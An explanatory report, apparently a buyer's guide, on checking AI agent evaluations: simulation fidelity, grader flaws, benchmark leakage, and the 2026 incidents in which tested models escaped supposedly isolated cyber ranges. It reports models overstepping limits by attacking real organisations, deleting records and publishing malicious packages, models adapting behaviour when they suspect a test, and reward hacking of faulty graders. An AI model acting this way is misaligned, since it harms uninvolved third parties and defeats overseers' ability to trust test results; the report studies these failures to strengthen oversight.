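To check the twin as a whole, the shop can run the same tasks in both the twin and the real system. Suppose it picks 200 difficult cases, since the agent would pass nearly all the routine ones in both places. Staff place real orders with their own cards and ask for refunds. The same people then play the customers in the twin, so that any consistent difference comes from the software. The results are as follows:

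| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes in the twin | 150 | 24 | 174 |
| Fails in the twin | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The agent succeeded on 87% of tasks in the twin and 78% in the real system. Results differed on 30 tasks, of which 24 succeeded only in the twin and 6 only in the real system. If the two systems were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 700 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the nine-point gap is about 4 to 14 points.

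The shop could correct for a known gap by subtracting nine points from the twin's score, but that wouldn't show which failures the twin missed. Of the 44 tasks the agent failed in the real system, it also failed only 20 (45%) in the twin. A vendor might prefer to report that the twin and the real system agreed on 85% of tasks, though two unrelated tests with these pass rates would agree on 71% by chance.

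Similar averages don't rule out this problem. Suppose instead that 132 tasks pass in both systems, 24 pass only in the twin, 24 pass only in reality and 20 fail in both. The success rate is now 78% in both systems, but the twin misses 24 of the 44 real failures. The averages match because the twin's 24 false alarms offset the 24 failures it misses. A vendor that advertises how closely its twin's scores match real ones should therefore provide all four counts.

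Some disagreement is due to the agent rather than the twin. If the agent fails a task half the time, even a perfect twin will miss half of those failures on a single run. The shop can measure this by running the tasks twice in the real system. If the two real runs disagree on 12 tasks, about 12 of the 30 disagreements with the twin would probably have occurred even with a perfect twin. The twin would then be somewhat better than the 45% suggests, but chance would still not explain why it is so much easier than the real system.

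A clean report is weaker evidence of reliability when the twin misses failures. If the twin reveals only 45% of real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 500 clean runs rises from 0.6% to 1.3%, or about 265 mistakes a month for the shop. This assumes that the twin reveals the same share of failures in ordinary refunds as in the 200 hard cases.

The shop should ask the vendor to investigate the 24 missed failures. If 15 of them involved time-outs, adding time-outs to the twin might let it catch 35 of the 44 failures, or 80%, instead of 20. Because the vendor would have seen these tasks before making the repair, the shop should test it on new ones.

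### Whether the evaluator tested the right version

An accurate copy of the payment system is little help if the evaluator connects a different agent from the one in the real system. The same model can behave differently depending on how the evaluator accesses it. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reports that Anthropic's Claude gave different answers through the developer interface and the chatbot. It also reports that Anthropic and Meta had said their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to the developer interfaces.

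Such differences can lead to disputes. Suppose an evaluator asks a model election questions through the developer interface and finds many wrong answers. The company that made the model could object that voters use the chatbot, which has extra safeguards. If the chatbot were wrong just as often, the missing safeguards couldn't explain the errors. To measure how much the choice of interface matters, the evaluator could ask every question through both interfaces on the same day and compare the answers one by one.

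An evaluator can also avoid much of the argument by reporting exactly which product it used. States United's *AI and Elections* collected 402 responses in early 2026 under three conditions: a free ChatGPT subscription, Google AI in a private browsing session, and Google AI through an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic pages. Readers can tell which of the three resembles their own use.

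The evaluator should connect to the model the same way the shop does. This may well be through the developer interface, because businesses commonly build agents on it. A good result from the developer's public chatbot would then be weak evidence that the shop's agent will work well.

### When the agent suspects a test

Even a close copy may contain signs that it is a copy. For example, every order might date from the same afternoon, or a customer's address might change between two screens. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test. It therefore advises builders of test environments to keep their data and tools consistent.

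Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which is part of a wider problem with overseeing them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It finds that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

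Developers have begun to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices, but this does not measure how the suspicion affects the results. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for its recent models. Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model regarded the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

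In the worst case for a buyer, an agent never fails when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of 500 clean runs, only 285 runs are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%. If it suspects a test in 90% of them, only 50 are informative and the limit is about 6%. The refund agent would probably still fail sometimes when it suspects a test, because many of its mistakes would come from misunderstanding an order or a policy. Suspicion wouldn't correct those misunderstandings, though it might make the agent more careful.

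Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make an agent behave worse. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking at the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it had acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

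Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A deployer should investigate every failure in the twin, but give less weight to a result with no failures if the agent's reasoning often mentions being tested.

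The shop can also check whether the agent's underlying model can tell the twin from real use. It could take 50 conversations from each, remove names and dates, and ask the model to sort them. Guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score of 90 would be clear evidence that the twin differs from reality in ways a model can detect. The model's explanations might help the vendor find the differences. A score near 50 would be less conclusive, because an agent that can act in the twin may notice things that aren't in a transcript.

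### How much evidence a decision needs

No simulation matches reality in every respect, so a buyer has to decide how much evidence is enough. Makers of medical devices faced this question before makers of AI agents did. They use computer models to predict things such as how an implant will bear a load, and regulators have to judge whether to trust the predictions. Under V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the engineering society ASME, the evidence a model needs depends on the decision it will inform. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* describes the standard as a way to determine how much rigour a specific use requires, rather than a step-by-step manual.

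Under V&V 40, a manufacturer first states the question it has to answer and how the simulation will help answer it. It then considers how much the answer depends on the simulation, compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the dependence and potential harm, the stronger the evidence for the simulation has to be. SimuTech Group's *New ASME V&V 40 Standard for Medical Devices Released* says the standard lists 13 factors, which cover whether the code solves its equations correctly, whether the results match the real world, and whether the comparisons with the real world are relevant to the intended use. For example, a paired test on refunds would be poor support for using the same twin to test how an agent handles fraud claims, because it would have little relevance to that use.

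The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has issued guidance based on V&V 40. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, but not standalone AI models, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA issues final guidance assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation*. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that plays a customer, so a buyer of agent tests can use the method but can't claim to comply with the guidance.

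Similarly, the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that it is credible, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. How closely the assessor examines a simulation tool depends on how badly people could be hurt and how much the tool's results influence the driving system. The rules also cover the competence of the people who run the simulation and whether it suits the roads and conditions where the vehicle will operate.

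The same method gives different answers for a single refund agent, depending on what the shop wants to let it do:

| Decision | Cost of being wrong | Dependence on the twin | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose between two versions of the agent, with staff approving every refund | Some wasted staff time | Low | A replay of logged requests |
| Let the agent issue refunds up to $30, with staff checking one in 20 | Small losses, which checks should reveal within weeks | Moderate | The replay, a paired test of 50 tasks and some conversations with people |
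| Let the agent issue refunds up to $100 with no checks | Larger losses that might go unnoticed | High | The replay, repeated monthly, a paired test of 200 tasks and 160 conversations with people |

The shop should set the standard for the twin before seeing the results. Suppose that, before letting the agent issue $100 refunds unchecked, the shop wants to be 95% confident that the twin reveals at least 80% of real failures. If the paired test produces 44 real failures, the twin has to reveal at least 40 of them. The twin that revealed 20 is far below this standard, so even a perfect score in it would not justify unchecked $100 refunds.

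The shop could pay for a better twin and test it again. It could also keep the $30 limit and have staff check more of the refunds, so that mistakes would cost less and the shop would rely less on the twin.

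## How to check the scoring and the secrecy of the tests

A twin that matches the real payment system can still produce a misleading score. The grader may pass refunds it should fail, or the agent may have already practised on the same tasks. A buyer can check the grader with little effort, but earlier practice is harder to detect because only the vendor and the developer know which tasks the agent has seen.

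### Three kinds of grader

| Grader | Cost to the vendor | A wrong pass | A wrong fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program that checks the final state | Mostly the writing, since each run then costs almost nothing | The refund is right, but the agent told the customer something false | The agent added a harmless note to the order, and the program allows no other changes |
| A model acting as judge | Development, plus computing for every run | The agent says it issued the refund, and the judge believes it | The judge adds a requirement that the task never stated |
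| A human expert | Paid time for every run | The reviewer skims a long transcript | The reviewer reads the refund policy more strictly than the shop does |

A scoring program marks every run the same way, but it accepts only the outcomes its author thought of. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. The agent had done the job in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One broken task was to find the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

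The errors varied with what the program checked. WebArena, which compares answers and web pages with expected ones, wrongly failed 5 of 23 attempts. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, scored all 24 correctly. The samples are small, but the results are encouraging for refunds, where a ledger gives the program definite records to compare.

Model judges can handle free text, but some are far too lenient. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that two existing judges passed at least 22% and 45% of failed attempts, while the paper's own judge passed between 1% and 8%. The new judge writes its criteria before seeing the attempt, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It also checks separately for side effects nobody asked for, so it might notice that the refund agent had opened forty other customers' card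 details. Rosset and colleagues credit the design for the improvement, though their judge also runs on a newer model than the other two. An expert needed 32 experiments over three weeks to build it, so a vendor that spent only an afternoon writing its judge's instructions probably has a less reliable judge.

Experts are expensive. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes per transcript, marking the 2,000 runs of the shop's test costs $20,000. Experts also disagree with each other. For *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, five people labelled 100 runs and were unanimous on only 68. The model judge matched them on 67 of those 68. It flagged nine runs that the majority had passed, but in eight of these, one or two of the people had also seen a violation. Some disagreements of this kind come from an unclear rule, and the shop can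 settle them by rewriting its refund policy.

### Three cheap checks

The easiest check is to submit an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The do-nothing agent passed tasks that asked for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because the grader only checked that the records were unchanged. The refund test could easily have the same flaw. If 120 of the 400 scenarios call for a refusal, an agent that ignores every customer would score 30%. The vendor can fix this by also checking that the reply gives the right reason for refusing.

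Next, the buyer can test the grader with solutions already known to be good or bad. *Veritas* (2026) took the correct fix for each of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and removed one piece. In 36 of the tasks, the incomplete fix still got full marks. The shop's finance staff can do the same by completing a refund correctly and then changing one thing, such as the amount, the card or a statement in the reply. If they submit 60 bad solutions and the grader rejects them all, it probably passes fewer than 5% of solutions with mistakes like these. The good solutions should include unusual approaches that the policy allows.

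A vendor can automate part of this checking. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes how ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, keeps a test only if the original program passes it and a dummy program fails it. This removes useless tests, but a nearly correct solution is much harder to catch than a dummy.

Finally, experts can re-grade a sample of runs without seeing the original marks, and they should sample passes and failures separately. Suppose 20 of the shop's 2,000 runs are bad, and the judge catches 78% of bad runs but also fails 5% of good ones. It will report about 115 failures, of which 16 are real. Experts can re-grade all of these in under 20 hours. The other four bad runs are among the 1,885 passes, and a random sample of 100 passes has about a 20% chance of including any of them. For an agent that rarely fails, testing the judge on known bad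 solutions is therefore a better way to measure wrong passes.

A high rate of agreement between the judge and the experts can also mislead buyers. In this example, a grader that passed every run would agree with perfect experts 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus that chance agreement. Here it would be zero. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement between its judge and people who re-marked attempts blind, with a kappa of 0.94. Those two figures imply that passes and failures were fairly evenly split, so the judge was tested on many of each.

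### The early evidence and a checklist

Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks. In seven, a pass didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven had some tasks that were impossible or that an agent could pass without the skill being tested. All ten had gaps in their reporting.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench | Credit for replies that contain the right text among much else | Up to 40% too high |
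| SWE-Lancer | Agents could reach the test files | A perfect score was possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Too narrow a range of test inputs | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, web-browser tasks | The websites had changed since the tests were written | 28 points too low for one agent |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show how much an agent could gain by exploiting faults in the graders. An agent that simply tried to do the work would gain much less, but an agent trained against a faulty grader may learn to exploit its faults, which is known as reward hacking.

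The checklist sets different requirements for each type of grader. A program that matches text should accept equivalent wording and detect the word "not". A program that checks records should allow every acceptable final state and also check records the agent had no reason to change. The vendor should provide evidence that a model judge is accurate, consistent and hard to fool. For all graders, the vendor should clear data from earlier runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and report how a trivial agent scores.

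Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, and reduced its overestimate of the agents' success by 33 percentage points. Most of that reduction came from fixing one fault in the grader, which had counted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack had worked.

### Audits in 2026

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues later used AI agents to inspect far more tasks, 34,285 from 168 benchmarks (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026). Their auditor reported major problems in 25.7% of tasks overall, 20.6% of tasks for agents and 42.2% of tasks on safety and alignment. People reviewed 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%, so the real shares may be somewhat lower. The auditor also missed some faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line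 tasks, had independently proposed repairs to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues counted 21 faults in those tasks, of which the auditor found 14.

These audits are cheap, so a vendor can't cite expense as a reason for not having audited its tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost under $15. At that rate, auditing the shop's 400 scenarios would cost about $120, plus an expert's time to review the findings. A separate audit with the same method found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of research tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them.

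Two of the best-known coding benchmarks lost OpenAI's support within five months. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks taken from real software projects, which OpenAI paid engineers to check in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

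In July OpenAI retracted that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final review found 200 broken tasks, and a review with five engineers per task found 249. Some tests were too strict or too lax, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The auditor had reported the problem to the project and received no reply.

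The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is suspiciously high for a test with this many faults. OpenAI's two reviews found that 23% to 25% of the tasks were too strict, incomplete or misleading, not counting those whose only fault was that their tests were too lax. A model that failed all of those faulty tasks could score at most 77%, so the top models must have passed some of them by guessing well, remembering the answer or finding it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

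The audits disagree about whether graders are usually too strict or too lenient, largely because they examined different cases. Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, and OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so both were bound to find mostly graders that were too strict. *Veritas* also submitted flawed solutions and found that graders were more often too lenient. In a second suite, with tasks such as pricing options, it confirmed faults in the graders of 27 of 82 tasks. A deployer should worry more about leniency, because people will investigate a wrongly failed solution but not a wrongly passed one.

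### When a vendor sells both training and tests

OpenAI's February audit also showed how training on a test's contents can make its scores unreliable. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning reproduced the name of a setting from the software's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming.

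Those tasks were public, so developers could have trained on them by accident. A vendor that sells similar environments for training and for testing creates the same problem as part of its business. Vetto, for example, offers 50 held-out tasks as a test and recommends the same kind of task for training, though this doesn't mean it has sold those 50 tasks. Vetto also argues that a model that has seen a program's code can't necessarily rebuild the program from its behaviour.

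Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of unfamiliar cases correctly and 99% of cases it has practised. If it has practised 40% of the tasks in the test, it will score 93.6%. The shop wanted at least 92% and will think the agent meets that standard, but it will handle only 90% of customers' cases correctly.

The vendor can measure this effect by writing all the tasks at once, keeping a random half secret, and selling only the other half for training. Any later difference in scores between the halves comes from training on the sold tasks or from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 90%, the vendor needs about 430 tasks in each half. Comparing old tasks with ones written a year later is less reliable because the new ones may be harder.

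Even this comparison misses some of the problem, because the secret tasks use the same copied software and the same grader. If an agent learns that the copy never times out, or that the judge gives long apologies higher scores, its scores will rise on both halves. *CUA-Universe* uses one judge both to score agents and to select their training data. Its human check is a good safeguard, but a vendor that works this way should repeat the check after training, when the agent may have learned what the judge overlooks. The shop can also look for this effect by comparing the agent's results in the twin with its results on real refunds, both before and after training.

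### What to ask for

| Request | What it helps with | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate teams for training tasks and tests | Stops writers from reusing their own ideas | Works poorly at a vendor with 15 employees |
| Dated holdouts, with a digital fingerprint of each file | Shows that the tasks existed on a given date and haven't changed since | Doesn't show who has read them |
| Records of who has bought or run each task | Identifies developers that may have trained on it | Depends on the vendor's honesty and its other contracts |
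| Fresh tasks, written after the agent's training ended | Rules out practice on those exact tasks | Doesn't rule out practice in the same environment |

Fresh tasks are the most convincing of these but also the most expensive. A hundred at $1,000 each cost $100,000. The shop can save much of that by writing its own tasks from last month's customer messages, which no developer could have seen unless the shop's existing software sent them to a developer.

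*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked tasks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. A private buyer can ask for the same things. The second score is especially useful because the gap between the two scores shows how much the faulty tasks affect the result.

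### Keeping tests secret while they run

A holdout can also leak during the test. If the developer hosts the model, every task passes through its computers. Evaluators have usually relied on the developer's promise not to keep the data. The alternative was for the developer to hand over its model, which few would do.

Google tried a technical solution in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests inside a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. This hid the questions from Google and hid the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from the evaluators. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the unpublished questions came from Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry group MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,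 frontier-class AI model*. The test ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust its hardware. Testing the refund agent this way would be harder, because the copied payment system and the grader would have to be inside the sealed area too. For now, a shop will probably have to settle for a no-retention promise in its contract.

In a simpler arrangement, a public body holds the test. NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July. NIST accepts datasets that nobody else can access, runs volunteers' models on them, and publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty. The people who supply the data learn how leading models perform on their own problem, and developers can't train on the data.

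The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST describes the first tasks as image analysis, so they don't yet resemble the work an agent does in business software. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks but will accept very few in the first phase. A retailers' association might eventually be able to submit a set of refund cases. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that NIST doesn't endorse any product it tests.

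### Whether secret tests serve users better

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study what happens when evaluators keep their benchmarks secret. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 rounds, developers decide which skills to improve, partly to raise their benchmark scores. Each benchmark's score is a weighted average of skills such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. The main outcome is the gap between that score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark.

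In runs where language models made the strategic decisions, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, it widened the gap on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When simple rules replaced the language models, the gap changed in the same direction on 12 of the 13.

The gap widened because the private tests weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and a developer's model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. Its public score is 0.57. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the score rises to 0.60, although the model is no better at medicine. If the public score already overstated the model's ability, the private score overstates it more. When Dave and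 colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the secrecy of the tests, the gap did not consistently widen on any benchmark.

This gives buyers a reason to check that the holdout has the same mix of tasks as the published examples. If a tenth of the shop's refunds involve gift cards, about a tenth of the secret tasks should too.

Dave and colleagues also ran a small comparison in which developers paid the evaluator for each submission, published their best result and could buy early access to new benchmarks. This widened the average gap by 0.011 and 0.008 in two runs with language models. The effect on competition was unclear, since market concentration fell in those two runs but tended to rise in 30 runs with simple rules. Publishing the best of several scores would be expected to widen the gap, but two runs can't show by how much in practice.

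The simulation's results depend heavily on the researchers' choices of skills, benchmark weights and what makes customers satisfied. When the researchers measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. They present the findings as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards, and they are unsure whether the results apply where business customers run their own trials, as the shop would.

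## How to check that the environment is sealed and that failures are reported

An agent that escapes its test environment can harm people who never agreed to take part. Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests all ran in environments from one vendor, Irregular, that should have had no internet access.

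Containment controls stop an agent from reaching anything outside the test. In this case neither the vendor nor its customers had checked them, although containment is easier to check than fidelity or scoring because a connection either works or fails.

### The open connection

Developers use Irregular's cyber ranges, or mock networks, to test how dangerous a model might be before releasing it. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* presents Irregular's work inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as an advantage. Sequoia led the 2025 investment that valued Irregular at $450 million, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Because Irregular works for competing developers, one fault could affect several of them at once.

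In the exercises, a model had to find secret information on another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but its machine could reach the internet because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual when a developer measures a model's full ability.

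For one exercise, Irregular made up a company name that happened to match a real web address. In most runs, the model stayed inside the mock network, where it was instructed to look. In a few, it found the real company online and attacked it instead.

Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents, which spanned six of 141,006 runs. On 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident two days later, according to OpenAI (2026).

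Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access, which its staff found in August while collecting records for METR. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported on 9 September that its staff had then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A buyer should treat the first count that a vendor or developer publishes as a minimum.

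Google confirmed its part later that month (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives details of Meta's case.

| Model | Date of incident | What it did | Made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Broke into third parties' systems | 9 September |
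| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | April or later | Attacked the company with the matching name, copied user data and deleted records | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | 30 July |
| Anthropic research model | April or later | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped | 30 July |
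| Google's Gemini | May | Got into three companies' systems | 18 September |
| An OpenAI model | Not public | Broke into the website with the matching name and used its passwords | 4 August |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | Got into a website and changed its database | 5 August |

The models' behavior was partly to blame. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. When its researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

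Constantin sees the affair mainly as a supplier management problem. Anthropic's later findings show that the models were more at fault than this view implies, but a buyer can't retrain a model, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) likewise concludes from an incident of its own that an environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

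### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular published its account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. Testing a model before release typically involves thousands of simulations, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Its staff normally check that a made-up company name has no real owner, but this web address was little known and they missed it. Incidents arose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular said the incidents were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks anyway.

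The low rate fits Anthropic's first count of about 1 incident in 23,500 runs, but even a low rate makes incidents likely at this volume. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of 5,000 independent simulations would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident, and ten such tests would have a chance above 99%. Both companies' totals also include many exercises that gave the model little reason to look outside the environment. The share of the faulty exercise's runs that led to an incident would be more useful, but neither company has published it.

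Irregular also argued that tests sometimes need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use it, and unnamed executives told Calcalist the same. The argument has some merit, and AISI allowed internet access for this reason. But it doesn't excuse these incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic both expected the tests to be isolated.

Outside experts criticized Irregular's postmortem. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular treated the cases as one incident while also describing internet access as a problem behind many. He also noted that Irregular had given three explanations for the name clash: someone made a mistake, the address was too obscure to find, or new addresses can appear after a test is written. Woodward said that Irregular's proposed remedy,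 rechecking names, would directly address only the last of these. That seems a little harsh, since a second search might find an address that the first one missed.

His broader complaint was that Irregular gave no dates, no names of people responsible for the repairs and no way to verify them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. He is nearly right, since outsiders can't check the figure of 1 in 10,000, for example, but they can compare some of Irregular's statements with what its customers published, and two don't match well. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but Google didn't confirm its part until weeks later.

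The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether anyone notified the affected third parties. Irregular does say in its post that it ensured they were notified, but not who told them or when.

### How a public body reported a similar failure

AISI also had an incident that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge with seven models on two mock networks, and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Starting on 25 July, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including the attack by Mythos 5 that Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* is much more specific than Irregular's post.

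| Fact | Irregular | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total runs | No total | 122 |
| Runs that went wrong | "A handful", fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 10, with 19 unsanctioned actions |
| Models | Not named | 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Dates of start, detection and containment | None | All three |
| Third parties | "Notified" | GitHub, the code-sharing site, and users the agent had contacted; other affected parties |
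| Outside review | None mentioned | Planned with METR |

An outsider could disprove some of AISI's figures if they were false. OpenAI's separate account agrees with AISI's on the two actions by OpenAI's model, and GitHub could have contradicted AISI's description of what happened on its site. AISI also admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and that faulty prompts in some runs led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution.

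By AISI's counts, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates aren't directly comparable with Irregular's, because AISI used one difficult challenge and deliberately left internet access open.

AISI can be frank more easily because it has no customers to lose and publishing such findings is part of its job. But it wasn't quicker in every respect. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, while Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic.

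### What has happened since

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

When it does, buyers should check what the investigation covered. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI for its earlier review of the Hugging Face attack, though it used about $400,000 of free model credits. That review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. A review of the Irregular incidents with similar limits could explain the models' behaviour without showing whether the environment is now safe.

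Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests securely, but had not announced a publication date by 3 November. It has reportedly cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them (Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with the company, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

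In August, neither Irregular nor its customers would say whether they had informed regulators. No regulator appears to have announced action against Irregular since then, and California's suit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack.

### Commercial pressure or ordinary error

The fault can be explained without commercial incentives, since AISI sells nothing and its test went wrong too. Anthropic found various misconfigured sandboxes when it examined its internal tests, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. People make mistakes in complicated systems, and it is easy to choose a company name that turns out to be real.

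Deadlines probably made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured, citing time pressures. But haste on one job can't be the whole explanation, because testing a connection takes minutes and incidents occurred from January to July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked the configuration.

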